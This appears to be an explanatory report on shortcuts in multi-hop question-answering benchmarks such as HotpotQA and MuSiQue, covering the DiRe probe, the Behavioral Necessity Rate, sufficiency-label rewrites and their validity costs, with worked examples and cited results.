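# Rewriting question-answering benchmarks to remove shortcuts: methods, costs to validity, and checks

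## Shortcuts in question-answering benchmarks and the aims of a rewrite

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to score and compare language models. Most are designed to test a particular skill. One much-studied group uses multi-hop questions, which require connecting two or more facts, often from different documents. But scores count only right answers, and a model can often reach a right answer by a shortcut, a method that doesn't use the skill being tested.

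Researchers who find shortcuts in a dataset can collect a new one or rewrite the old one by deleting or adding passages, swapping names and dates, rephrasing questions, or attaching new labels. Rewriting saves the labour of collecting questions again and allows a direct comparison of old and new scores. However, a change that blocks a shortcut can also make a sound question wrong, unanswerable or pointless.

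### The parts of an item

Much of the work on shortcuts concerns *HotpotQA*, a dataset of 112,779 questions by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018). They showed paid crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that needed both. In one pair, the first paragraph describes the only album by the band Malfunkshun, whose singer Andrew Wood later joined Mother Love Bone. The second describes Mother Love Bone and mentions that Wood died days before the planned release of its debut album, *Apple*. The worker asked for the former band of the member who died just before *Apple* came out, and the answer is Malfunkshun.

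Each item has a question, an answer and a context, which is the set of passages the model receives with the question. In HotpotQA's standard setting, the context is ten paragraphs in shuffled order. A worker wrote the question from two of them. The other eight are distractors, passages that the answer does not depend on, found by searching Wikipedia for paragraphs that share words with the question. The workers also marked the sentences they had relied on. These supporting facts are important for rewriting because a program can delete or alter the necessary evidence only if the dataset identifies it.

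Most HotpotQA questions are bridge questions, like the one about Wood, where one paragraph leads to the other through a shared entity. The rest compare two things. Yang and colleagues already had shortcuts in mind when they designed the comparisons. They noted that asking whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK is a poor multi-hop question because the Iron Maiden article alone gives the answer, whereas asking whether the bands come from the same country requires both articles.

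Researchers usually report two scores, both of which go back to an earlier reading-comprehension dataset, *SQuAD* (2016). Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to an accepted answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words by combining the share of predicted words that appear in the answer with the share of the answer's words that appear in the prediction.

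### One question, two ways to the answer

This report's running example comes from *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020). The question is which country gained independence when the Cold War began. One passage dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. The intended reasoning is to find the year in the first passage and use it to identify India in the second.

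A model can answer without using the first passage. If India is the only country in the context with an independence date, the model only needs to look for a country with one. It can even get full credit for identifying its evidence by finding the only passage about the Cold War and, separately, the only passage about independence. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning because the model doesn't connect information from the two passages.

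Suppose the context also had a passage giving 1957 as the year of Ghana's independence. With the question unchanged, the shortcut would leave two candidates and no way to choose between them, while the intended route would still work. Whether a question is multi-hop in practice therefore depends on both the question and its context, which is why rewriting a context is worthwhile.

### What single-hop models achieved in 2019

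In 2019, two groups showed the extent of this problem by building models that could not connect facts and measuring how well the models performed.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, used a version of the language model BERT that read the question with one paragraph at a time, so nothing in one paragraph could affect how it read another. For each paragraph, the model produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. The model scored 67.08 F1 on HotpotQA's validation questions, while the best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.76 on the hidden test set.

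Min and colleagues found that people could also answer bridge questions with one of the two supporting paragraphs missing. They gave graduate students 200 of these questions, each with the paragraph containing the answer and the eight distractors. The students scored 82.06 F1, only about five points below the 87.37 scored by others who saw all ten paragraphs.

To find out why, the researchers went through 100 bridge questions by hand:

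- 27% did require both hops.
- 35% had weak distractors. One asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects, and only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal (the bonobo, once called the pygmy chimpanzee).
- 26% had redundant conditions. One asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had a single founder, so the rest of the description is idle.
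- 8% had all the necessary information in one sentence.

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. Yang and colleagues had judged 92% of their development questions to be multi-hop. Much of the gap between that figure and the 27% probably comes from what each group examined, since a question can require two steps when read alone but only one when read with its ten paragraphs. The 27% also covers only bridge questions. On comparison questions that clearly needed both paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first, the single-paragraph model did little better than chance.

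In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scored each sentence against the question independently and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked correctly for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, where random choice would be correct for 5.4%, and for 66.1% of questions in WikiHop, another multi-hop dataset. One HotpotQA question asks for the head-office city of the hotel company to which the Oberoi family belongs. The intended chain goes from the family to the Oberoi Group to Delhi, but the sentence containing "Delhi" also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so matching words is enough to find it.

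These figures slightly overstate how well the shortcut works, because finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer. Chen and Durrett point out that some sentences contain several plausible answers, and a model needs other context to choose between them. On SQuAD, where few questions need more than one hop, the same model found the right sentence 88.0% of the time. HotpotQA's extra hop therefore made the shortcut less effective, but by much less than the benchmark's design implied.

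Their other test removed the passages. WikiHop supplies a list of candidate answers, and a model that saw only the question and the candidates chose correctly 59.7% of the time, better than one published system that read the passages. In some items, only one candidate is the right type of answer. For example, if the question asks for a person's employer and the list contains only one organization, a model can choose it without reading the passages.

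A drop in score right after a rewrite is weak evidence that the shortcut has gone, because the score may recover once the model is retrained on the new questions. Min and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of better distractors, replacing the eight distractors with paragraphs that their own single-hop model wrongly picked as the source of the answer. The model's score fell from 67.08 to 46.84 F1, but it rose to 60.10 after they retrained the model on questions with distractors of the new kind. The new distractors had lowered the score of one trained model without making two hops necessary.

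Tests that required searching all of Wikipedia were also inconclusive. The single-paragraph model scored only 38.40 F1, and 39.12 when given 500 retrieved paragraphs. Adding the two supporting paragraphs to the 500 raised the score to 53.12, so a large part of the model's difficulty was in finding the right paragraphs.

### Whether a model can cheat and whether it does

The 2019 experiments showed that at least one model can do well on these datasets without connecting facts. Trivedi and colleagues observed that this does not show how much any other model does the same. A system that reads all ten paragraphs together might score 70 by taking the same shortcuts, following the intended chain, or mixing the two differently from question to question, and we could not tell which from the score alone.

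To learn about a particular model, researchers have to change its input. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 300 HotpotQA questions. Average accuracy was 81.2% with the full context and 69.7% with one piece of supporting evidence removed. It was 81.5% when a similar amount of background text was removed instead, so the drop came from the missing evidence and not from deleting text in itself. Among questions the models had answered correctly, an average of only 16.6% of the evidence deletions led to a wrong answer, which Tao and colleagues call the Behavioral Necessity Rate. Eight years after HotpotQA's release, most of its supporting facts are still not necessary for answering its questions.

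Even this does not quite show what the models do with the full context. A model may use both passages when it has them and guess when one is missing, and Trivedi and colleagues make a similar reservation about their own tests. Or the model may remember that the Cold War began in 1947 and connect that date to the passage on India, which is two-step reasoning with one step from memory. Deletion shows that the model could answer without the passage. This is arguably more useful to a benchmark designer, because it means a correct answer is not evidence that the model used the passage.

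### Routes to close and properties to keep

Tao and colleagues list several ways around an intended chain, and together with the earlier findings they give a rewrite four routes to close.

Surface cues are matches in wording or type that identify the answer, as in the Oberoi sentence and the bonobo question. Partial evidence is a subset of the supporting facts that is enough to settle the answer. The two can overlap, as in the India shortcut, which relies on one passage and on a cue about countries and dates, but they can require different repairs. Adding more animals to the context would fix the bonobo question. The Kaiser Ventures question itself has to change, because the company has only one founder however many other industrialists the context mentions. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), who built the multi-hop dataset *MuSiQue* to avoid shortcuts, list such over-specific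 wording among their causes.

Unannotated alternative evidence is a passage that could replace a supporting fact but isn't marked as one in the dataset. For example, one HotpotQA question is whether the game designer Greg Costikyan had the same profession as John Dolmayan. If the paragraph on Dolmayan is deleted, a paragraph on the band System of a Down can still list him as the drummer. Such evidence seems to be rare in HotpotQA. In the 2020 study by Trivedi and colleagues, people checked 115 unmarked paragraphs and found two that could replace a supporting one. Even a low rate matters when a method deletes passages and labels the question unanswerable.

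The last route is memory, since models are trained on Wikipedia. *LastingBench* (2025) reports exact-match scores of up to 0.41 on HotpotQA with no context, and *Hi-Q* (2026) reports 25.0% for GPT-5 on MuSiQue.

A rewrite should close all four shortcuts and still give the same test, since making a question unanswerable would also remove its shortcuts. This means, first, that the task should stay the same. When Chen and Durrett converted HotpotQA to multiple choice with ten options, their model got 68.0% right without the passages. They had picked the wrong options at random, which probably made the problem worse, but the new format had created a shortcut that the original lacked.

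The labels also have to stay correct. If an editor moves the start of the Cold War to 1957 and adds the passage on Ghana, the answer becomes Ghana, and an answer key that still lists India will mark every careful reader wrong. The item must also stay answerable from its context or be labeled unanswerable. Without the passage on the Cold War, a reader who does not already know when it began has no grounds for choosing India, even if India is the only country to choose from.

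The intended skill is the hardest thing to preserve in a rewrite. Adding twenty pages of irrelevant text to the Cold War question would lower scores by making the relevant passages harder to find, but the shortcut would survive if India remained the only country with an independence date. The answer format can also add difficulty unrelated to the intended skill. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 21.1% required structured output, which can itself be a challenge. It advises anyone who adapts an existing dataset to document each change, explain how it improves the measurement, and report results on the old and new versions side by side.

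### Construct validity and criterion validity

These requirements draw on an older idea from psychology called construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the skill it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain it with a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if it is used only to describe sweating. But if somebody claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the investigator has to look for evidence that distinguishes this from other explanations, such as that the test measures academic ambition.

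An F1 of 67 on HotpotQA accurately describes a model's performance on that benchmark, but it may not measure multi-hop reasoning, because the model could reach that score by matching entity types and words. The single-hop experiments supported this second explanation. The aim of a rewrite is to build items on which multi-hop reasoning and matching would produce different scores.

Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts performance on other tasks that need the same skill. To measure it, an investigator correlates the scores with an independent measure, called the criterion. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks but will use a block test if it predicts something that matters on the job. For multi-hop questions, a criterion might be how well the same models answer questions from documents that nobody prepared as a test.

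*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) argues that cleaner items in revised tests of commonsense reasoning are an improvement but do not by themselves show that the scores predict anything better. Filtering may leave the models' ranking unchanged, and extensive rewriting may change it because the new items measure a different mixture of abilities.

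## Probe instances that split the evidence

The single-hop models of 2019 showed how much a purpose-built program could score without connecting facts. For their 2020 study of disconnected reasoning, Trivedi and colleagues wanted a test that would work on any model, including one that reads all ten paragraphs together. They made probe instances, which are copies of a question that each lack some of the supporting facts. If a model can still reach the right output by pooling what it finds in the separate copies, that output didn't require connecting the facts.

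### Building the DiRe probe

For a question with two supporting facts, the probe works as follows:

1. Delete one supporting fact from the context and run the model on the rest.
2. Put it back, delete the other supporting fact, and run the model again.
3. Combine the two outputs by a fixed rule that involves no reasoning.
4. Score the result against the original answer key.

For answers, the rule keeps whichever one the model gave with more confidence. For support identification, where the model must list the passages the answer depends on, the rule takes the union of the two lists. Trivedi and colleagues call these combinations trivial because nothing the model reads in one context can affect how it processes the other.

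Suppose a question asks which country gained independence when the Cold War began. Without the Cold War passage, India is still the only country with an independence date, and a model might answer "India" with a confidence of 0.9. Without the India passage, no country fits, and the model might give another name with a confidence of 0.3. The rule keeps "India", the more confident answer, so the model gets full credit on the probe. It can also get full credit for identifying the supporting passages, by marking the India passage in one context and the Cold War passage in the other.

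Adding the passage that dates Ghana's independence to 1957 gives the model a second candidate. Without the Cold War passage, it has no grounds for preferring either country. Without the India passage, Ghana is the only country left, and a model that just looks for an independence date will probably answer "Ghana" with high confidence. The rule then keeps "Ghana", which is wrong. A model that connects facts will also do badly on these probe instances, but it can still answer the original question when it has both passages. A benchmark designer wants this combination of a high score with the full context and a low score on the probe.

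### Questions with more than two facts

The general definition covers any number of supporting facts. Let $C$ be the context, $F$ the set of supporting facts and $C \setminus F_1$ the context without the facts in $F_1$. A model $M$ meets the DiRe condition on a question $Q$ if there is some way to divide $F$ into two non-empty parts, $F_1$ and $F_2$, with no fact in both, such that

$$M(Q, C \setminus F_1) \oplus M(Q, C \setminus F_2) = \text{the correct output},$$

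where $\oplus$ is the trivial combination.

With $n$ facts there are $2^{n-1} - 1$ such splits. Each fact can go on either side, which gives $2^n$ arrangements. Two of these leave one side empty, and the rest count each split twice, with the sides swapped. Two facts have one split, three facts have three, and four facts have seven. Each split requires two runs of the model, so a four-fact question requires 14 runs.

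A question's probe score is its highest score over all the splits. Suppose the question asks for the capital of the country that gained independence when the Cold War began. A third supporting passage gives New Delhi as India's capital, and distractors name several other capitals. A model could ignore the Cold War, pick India as the only country with an independence date, and then look up its capital, connecting only two of the three facts. Any split that separates the India passage from the New Delhi passage would make this model fail, as if it needed the whole chain. The shortcut only shows up when the Cold War passage is on one side and the other two are together, so averaging over the three splits would hide most of it.

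Taking the maximum over splits gives a model more chances to be right by luck when a question has more splits. If each split had an independent 10% chance of a lucky answer, a question with seven splits would have a 52% chance of at least one. Splits of the same question aren't independent, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it could still distort comparisons of probe scores between two-hop and four-hop questions. HotpotQA questions have two supporting paragraphs and therefore one split, so the problem doesn't arise there.

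Longer chains can also make shortcuts more attractive, as Trivedi and colleagues pointed out when they built MuSiQue. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes a chain of $k$ steps with probability at most $p^k$. A shortcut that skips to the last step has a success rate that doesn't fall as the chain grows. With $p = 0.9$ and four steps, the intended route succeeds at most about 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time would beat it.

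### Scoring a model and scoring a dataset

The probe has two uses, and they give different numbers.

A model's designer can use the probe to estimate how much of the model's score could have come from disconnected reasoning. The designer trains the model on the original dataset, tests it on the probe instances, and takes the lower of the original and probe scores for each question. If the model scored 0.5 F1 with the full context and 1.0 on the probe, the question contributes 0.5, because a shortcut can't account for more credit than the model originally received. The average of these minimums is the model's DiRe score. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the rest of the original score to connected reasoning.

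To estimate how well any model could score on a dataset using shortcuts, the dataset's designer trains the strongest available model on the probe instances themselves. That model's probe score becomes the dataset's DiRe score. Training on the probes lets the model learn whatever shortcuts the dataset permits, including some that a model trained on full contexts never picked up. Trivedi and colleagues describe the result as an upper estimate, but a stronger model might find more shortcuts, so a low score holds only for the models tested so far.

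### HotpotQA results from 2020 to 2024

Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to XLNet, then a recent language model, and to the original HotpotQA baseline, a much simpler recurrent network. XLNet's answer F1 was 71.9. The probe could account for 54.4 of those points, which left 17.5 for connected reasoning. The older network scored 60.2, with about the same amount left for connected reasoning. On a stricter test that required both the answer and the supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead of the older network but only 3 points ahead in connected reasoning. Most of the apparent progress in multi-hop reasoning was probably progress in taking shortcuts. As a check, the researchers ran a model that reads one paragraph at a time, and it scored nearly the same on the probe as on the original questions.

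XLNet trained on the probe instances reached 59.8 F1 on answers, 91.2 on identifying supporting paragraphs and 75.7 on supporting sentences. The high paragraph score means that a model can usually recognize each supporting paragraph without having seen the other, so asking models to name their evidence does little to prevent shortcuts in HotpotQA.

Other groups later used the probe to evaluate new systems. Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, tested four models that scored between 71.7 and 76.2 F1 on answers and between 44.5 and 50.3 on the probe. They subtracted each model's probe score from its answer score and called the difference, about 26 or 27 points, "real multi-hop reasoning". They read too much into this difference, because it also includes questions that a model failed on the probe only because the incomplete context was unfamiliar.

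The same problem affects their proposed training method. It reduced BERT's probe score for identifying supporting sentences from 64.1 to 54.6 F1, while the original score barely changed (83.8 to 82.8). They say the method penalizes cases where only one supporting fact is present. The lower probe score could therefore mean that the model had learned to connect facts, or only to respond differently to incomplete evidence.

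Their results also depend heavily on the metric. BERT's probe score for identifying supporting paragraphs was 73.9 by F1 but 17.3 by exact match. A likely reason is that a model trained to find two supporting paragraphs still returns two when only one is there. If the union contains both correct paragraphs and one wrong one, F1 is 0.8 and exact match is zero.

Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu (2023), in *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*, tested models that generate an answer instead of selecting a span of text. One standard system scored 75.2 F1 on the original questions and 51.1 on the probe. A larger version scored 79.4 and 53.5, so some of the gain from size was in disconnected reasoning. Their own system, which encodes links between the passages, scored 77.6 and 44.7 at the smaller size.

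They also had models write out the path to each answer, which sometimes revealed a shortcut. One question asks which creature of American folklore gained notoriety in 1964. The intended path goes from the article on Bigfoot to the one on the Dewey Lake Monster, also known as the Michigan Bigfoot. A model gave the right monster but named an article about Chessie, a sea monster, as its first step.

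All of these models had trained on HotpotQA, so they could have learned its shortcuts there. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) instead prompted Llama-2-13B with a few examples, without training it on HotpotQA. It scored 68.7 F1 on 4,174 original questions and 44.2 on 5,000 probe instances. Their simplified probe removes only the paragraph that leads to the answer's paragraph, and it doesn't combine outputs. The two sets also differ in size, so these figures can't be used to calculate a question-by-question minimum. They still suggest that a model can use a dataset's shortcuts without having trained on that dataset.

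### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) of Tao and colleagues drops the combination step and looks at each deletion separately. The model first answers every question with the full context, and only the questions it gets right count from then on. For each of these, the researchers delete one piece of supporting evidence at a time and record whether the answer is still correct:

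$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|I^+|} \sum_{i \in I^+} \frac{1}{|H_i|} \sum_{h \in H_i} (1 - D_{ih})$$

Here $I^+$ is the set of questions the model answered correctly with the full context, $H_i$ is the set of evidence pieces for question $i$, and $D_{ih}$ is 1 if the model still answers correctly without piece $h$ and 0 otherwise. A BNR of 100% means that the model answered incorrectly after every deletion.

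The formula averages within each question before averaging across questions, so long chains don't get extra weight. Suppose a model answers two questions correctly. The first has two pieces of evidence, and deleting only one of them changes the answer. The second has four, and deleting any of them changes the answer. The BNR is the average of 50% and 100%, or 75%, whereas pooling all six deletions would give 83%.

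BNR excludes questions that the model originally got wrong, so it can be high on a dataset where the model's accuracy is very low. A model that answers 5 out of 100 questions correctly and gets all five wrong after every deletion has a BNR of 100%. Tao and colleagues therefore report accuracy alongside BNR.

As a control, Tao and colleagues also delete background text of similar length. In their detailed comparison on MuSiQue, the two deletions had to match in length to within five tokens or 5%, whichever was larger. The control text can come from several places, so its position may not match that of the evidence. Between 96.6% and 97.8% of correct answers survived the control deletions, compared with 73.4% to 76.3% for evidence deletions. The control isn't part of the BNR formula, but it suggests that about three points of MuSiQue's BNR may have come from ordinary instability.

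### The audit of five datasets

Tao and colleagues measured BNR on 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of four other datasets. Two of these were HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which contains questions composed from Wikipedia using hand-written rules. The other two were adversarial. FalseCoTQA adds false chains of reasoning to MuSiQue questions, and the Plausible Distractors set by Bhuiya and colleagues supplements HotpotQA with invented passages that lead to a wrong answer. The figures are averages over DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max.

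| Dataset | BNR | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, background deleted | Accuracy, one piece of evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5% | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

MuSiQue did better than the other two standard datasets, as one would hope from its design, but by this measure about three quarters of the evidence in its questions was still unnecessary. The three models also gave similar results, which on HotpotQA, for instance, ranged from 15.6% to 17.2%.

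The researchers left the false chains in the adversarial datasets in place when they deleted real evidence. A model that lost a link in the correct chain could still follow a false one to a wrong answer, much as Ghana is available when the India passage is missing. This probably explains a large part of the higher BNR, although models still answered correctly after more than half of the deletions. FalseCoTQA's figure needs some caution because accuracy fell by almost four points when only background text was missing, so its questions seem more sensitive to deletion in general. And since the adversarial samples didn't pair each question with its original version, the table can't show exactly how much the false chains contributed.

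Subtracting the accuracy columns doesn't give BNR, because some deletions turned wrong answers into right ones. These raise the accuracy after deletion, but BNR leaves them out. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by 11.5 points from 81.2, a drop of about 14%, while BNR was 16.6%.

### When the two measures disagree

BNR and the DiRe probe can score the same question quite differently. In the original India example, the model still answers "India" without the Cold War passage but not without the India passage. One of the two deletions changes the answer, so the question adds one half to BNR. The DiRe probe combines the two outputs and counts the question as fully cheatable if the model is more confident in "India" than in its answer without the India passage.

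| Deletions that the correct answer survives | Contribution to BNR | DiRe answer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| One of the two | 1/2 | 1 if the correct answer has the higher confidence, otherwise 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

The measures disagree because BNR estimates how much of the evidence a model needs, while DiRe estimates whether the model can do without connecting it. If every question in a dataset had the same flaw as the India question, BNR would be 50%, while the DiRe score could be 100%. Longer chains widen the gap. A four-fact question with one fact that the model can skip scores 75% on BNR, although the model never needs the complete chain. Anyone who wants every step to be necessary should also report the share of questions for which the answer changes no matter which fact is deleted.

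Each HotpotQA question has two pieces of evidence, so a question whose answer changes after at least one deletion contributes at least one half to the BNR average. BNR is 16.6%, so such questions make up at most 33.2% of those answered correctly. For at least two thirds of the correctly answered questions, neither deletion changed the answer, and these questions would meet the DiRe condition whatever the model's confidence.

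The India shortcut can't explain those cases, because it needs the passage that contains the answer, and the models still gave these answers without the supporting sentences from either article. They must have produced the answer from memory, found it in other text, or guessed, which is easy when the answer is yes or no. This is a different problem from the one that Trivedi and colleagues studied in 2020. Their XLNet model could only answer yes, no or a span of text from the context, so it had little opportunity to supply a missing name from memory. Current models can do so freely, and fixing only the cues in the passages would not prevent it.

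### Limits of deletion tests

Both measures assume that a model's behavior with part of the evidence indicates how it behaves with all of it. If a model guesses only when a passage is missing, its lucky guesses will look like shortcuts. A model might also refuse to answer from an incomplete context even though it would have ignored the missing passage had it been there, and the measures would then miss a shortcut. To reduce such effects, Trivedi and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 1% and 5% of the probe instances before testing. The results hardly changed, which is reassuring for those models. Tao and colleagues did not fine-tune their models this way, and their control addresses only the amount of missing text.

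One alternative is to hide part of the question and keep the context whole. Trivedi and colleagues did this for MuSiQue, and they illustrate the flaw it catches with a HotpotQA question about a famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The intended first step is to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut. But a model can answer the second step even with Vonnegut's name blanked out, because the context mentions only one person known for a satirical novel. Hiding part of the question avoids partial contexts, but it requires every question to be broken into steps, and HotpotQA doesn't include that breakdown.

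The DiRe answer probe also needs confidence scores, and many commercial models return only text. Without the scores, a researcher can still find upper and lower limits on the share of questions that meet the condition. A two-fact question certainly meets it if the model is right in both partial contexts and fails it if the model is wrong in both. Only questions the model gets right in just one partial context remain uncertain. BNR doesn't need confidence scores, but its results depend on other choices, such as whether to delete a sentence or a whole paragraph and how to judge near-misses. Most published BNR figures also come from one run per condition, so random variation in a model's answers can make a piece of evidence look necessary.

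Finally, a correct answer after part of the evidence is deleted doesn't show how the model reached it. Trivedi and colleagues concede that their probe unfairly penalizes a model that supplies the missing fact from memory and connects it properly to the rest.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined models' hidden states on multi-hop questions that the models had answered correctly. It tried to decode each entity in the chain and noted the earliest layer at which this worked. If models followed the chain step by step, the intermediate entities should become decodable before the answer. On three-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer instead became decodable at around layer 5 on average, and the two intermediate entities at around layers 15 and 18. A model can evidently be right without computing the steps in the order that a dataset lists them. However, decoding an entity from a hidden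 state doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the answer.

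## Adding sufficiency labels to an existing dataset

The DiRe probe estimates how well a model could score on a benchmark by using shortcuts, but it doesn't change the benchmark. In the same 2020 study, Trivedi and colleagues proposed a rewrite called the contrastive support sufficiency transform. It pairs each question with several contexts, most of which are missing some of the supporting facts. For each context, the model must predict a sufficiency label, which records whether the context contains enough to answer the question. The model gets credit for its answer only if it predicts every label for that question correctly.

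The transform relies on models responding differently to missing evidence. A model that finds India without using the Cold War passage will still answer "India" when that passage is missing, whereas a model that connects the two passages will lack the information to identify which country the question refers to.

### Building the versions

Take a question with $n$ supporting facts in a context $C$ of $|C|$ passages. The transform works as follows:

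1. Pick $n-1$ distractors at random and put them on a removal list.
2. Make the sufficient version by deleting every distractor on the list. Keep the original answer and supporting facts as its key.
3. Make an insufficient version for every way of deleting at least one supporting fact but not all of them. If a version loses $k$ supporting facts, also delete $n-1-k$ distractors from the list. This version needs no answer in its key.

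A set of $n$ facts has $2^n$ subsets. Excluding the empty subset and the full one gives $2^n - 2$ insufficient versions, and the sufficient version makes $2^n - 1$ in total. Every version has $n-1$ passages removed, so $|C| - n + 1$ remain.

The India question has two supporting facts. If its context has ten paragraphs, the transform makes three versions of nine paragraphs each. One lacks a distractor, one lacks the Cold War passage and one lacks the India passage.

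For three facts, take the earlier question about the capital of the country that gained independence when the Cold War began. From ten paragraphs, the transform makes seven versions of eight:

| Supporting facts deleted | Distractors deleted | Number of versions | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | Sufficient |
| One | 1 | 3 | Insufficient |
| Two | 0 | 3 | Insufficient |

The sufficient version has to drop some distractors so that its length doesn't reveal its label. Otherwise, for a question with two facts, the sufficient version would have ten paragraphs and the insufficient ones nine, and a model could get every label right by counting. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) tested IIRC, a dataset whose contexts vary in size, and found that the number of passages alone scored 0.891 at ranking sufficient contexts above insufficient ones, where chance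 is 0.5. Equal length doesn't remove every trace of a deletion, though. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) could still recognize most contexts with a missing step from surface features such as word overlap with the question.

The random choice of which distractor to remove can also affect difficulty. If the passage on Ghana's independence is removed from the sufficient version, India has no competitor there, while the insufficient versions still contain Ghana. The model has to be given each version separately, because it could otherwise compare them and identify the missing passages.

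Because every question appears with both labels, a model can't predict the label from the question's topic or wording. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B without this pairing. They trained it to answer from sufficient contexts, all taken from multi-hop questions, and to abstain when given insufficient ones, all taken from single-hop questions. The model then answered 63.4% of multi-hop questions whose context was insufficient and refused 61.7% of single-hop questions whose context was sufficient, apparently because it had learned to recognize the type of question. When they trained it on both contexts for each question, these error rates were 18.1% and 7.7%.

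### The grouped score

Let $m$ be the benchmark's usual score for an answer, such as exact match or F1. The grouped score for a question $q$ is

$$m_{\text{group}}(q) = \begin{cases} m(q_{\text{suff}}) & \text{if the model labels all } 2^n - 1 \text{ versions correctly,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $q_{\text{suff}}$ is the sufficient version. If the model gets all the labels right but answers "Republic of India" instead of "India", it still receives an F1 of 0.5.

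Suppose the context of the India question also has the passage on Ghana and one that dates the start of the Korean War to 1950. Three imaginary models might do as follows:

| Model | Distractor deleted | Cold War passage deleted | India passage deleted | Grouped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connects the facts | Sufficient, "India" | Insufficient | Insufficient | 1 |
| Labels everything sufficient | Sufficient, "India" | Sufficient (wrong) | Sufficient (wrong) | 0 |
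| Tosses a coin for each label | Right half the time | Right half the time | Right half the time | 1/8 on average |

The figure in the last row is generous because it assumes that the guesser answers "India" whenever its labels are right. A guesser that knew the proportions could do slightly better by choosing "sufficient" one time in three. It would then get all three labels right with probability $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2$, or about 15%. With three supporting facts and seven versions, a guesser using the best rate would get all seven labels right less than 6% of the time.

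Grouping also prevents a model from scoring well by always choosing the more common label. A model that labeled everything insufficient would get two thirds of the labels right on two-fact questions but a grouped score of zero.

### How disconnected reasoning fails, and how it can still succeed

A model might search separately for the passage that best matches "when the Cold War began" and the one that best matches "country gained independence". With the full context, it finds both. After the Cold War passage is removed, its best match for the start of a war is the passage on Korea. That war began in 1950 and India became independent in 1947, but if the model never compares the two dates, it labels the context sufficient and scores zero.

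A model that required the words "Cold War" would label that version correctly but fail on the version without the India passage, which still has a passage on the Cold War and one on a country's independence, in this case Ghana's. Only the dates show that these two passages don't belong together.

If the context didn't mention Ghana, the careful model would pass. It could check separately whether any passage dates the Cold War and whether any passage dates a country's independence, and choose "sufficient" only if it found both. It would then label all three versions correctly without connecting the two facts. The transform therefore blocks disconnected reasoning only to the extent that the context contains passages that a model could mistake for the missing ones.

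Trivedi and colleagues tested a model of this kind, the single-paragraph model they had used to check their original probe. It labeled a context sufficient if it judged more than one paragraph to be supporting. Its answer F1 fell by about a third, from 67.4 on the original HotpotQA to 44.1 on the transformed version, so most of the shortcut remained.

### A probe for the transformed set

The transformed dataset therefore needs its own DiRe score. The original probe only tests whether a model can produce the answer and the supporting facts from separate parts of the evidence. The new probe also has to test whether the model can judge sufficiency that way.

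For a question with two facts, the probe uses three contexts of eight paragraphs:

| Deleted from the ten paragraphs | Correct label | What the model should return |
|---|---|---|
| The Cold War passage and a distractor | 0 (partial support) | The India passage, "India" |
| The India passage and a distractor | 0 (partial support) | The Cold War passage |
| Both supporting passages | −1 (no support) | Nothing that counts |

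In the transformed dataset, the label 0 means "insufficient", but here it means that part of the support is present. The extra label, −1, is for contexts with no support. A model that can tell these cases apart can detect each supporting fact when the other is missing. It could then label the three versions in the transformed dataset by checking for the two facts separately and choosing "sufficient" only when it found both. Without the third context, which has no support, a model could label everything "partial support" and be right every time.

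If any label is wrong, the score is zero. Otherwise, the probe combines and scores the outputs from the two contexts with partial support as the original probe does.

Because the labels have new meanings, researchers can't use this probe directly to test a model trained on the transformed dataset. They have to train a model on the probe itself, so the probe gives a DiRe score for the dataset but not for an individual model.

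### Results on HotpotQA

When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on this probe, the DiRe score for answers was 40.7 F1, down from 59.8 on the original HotpotQA. DiRe scores fell by 12 to 26 points across their measures, which covered answers, supporting paragraphs, supporting sentences and combinations of these.

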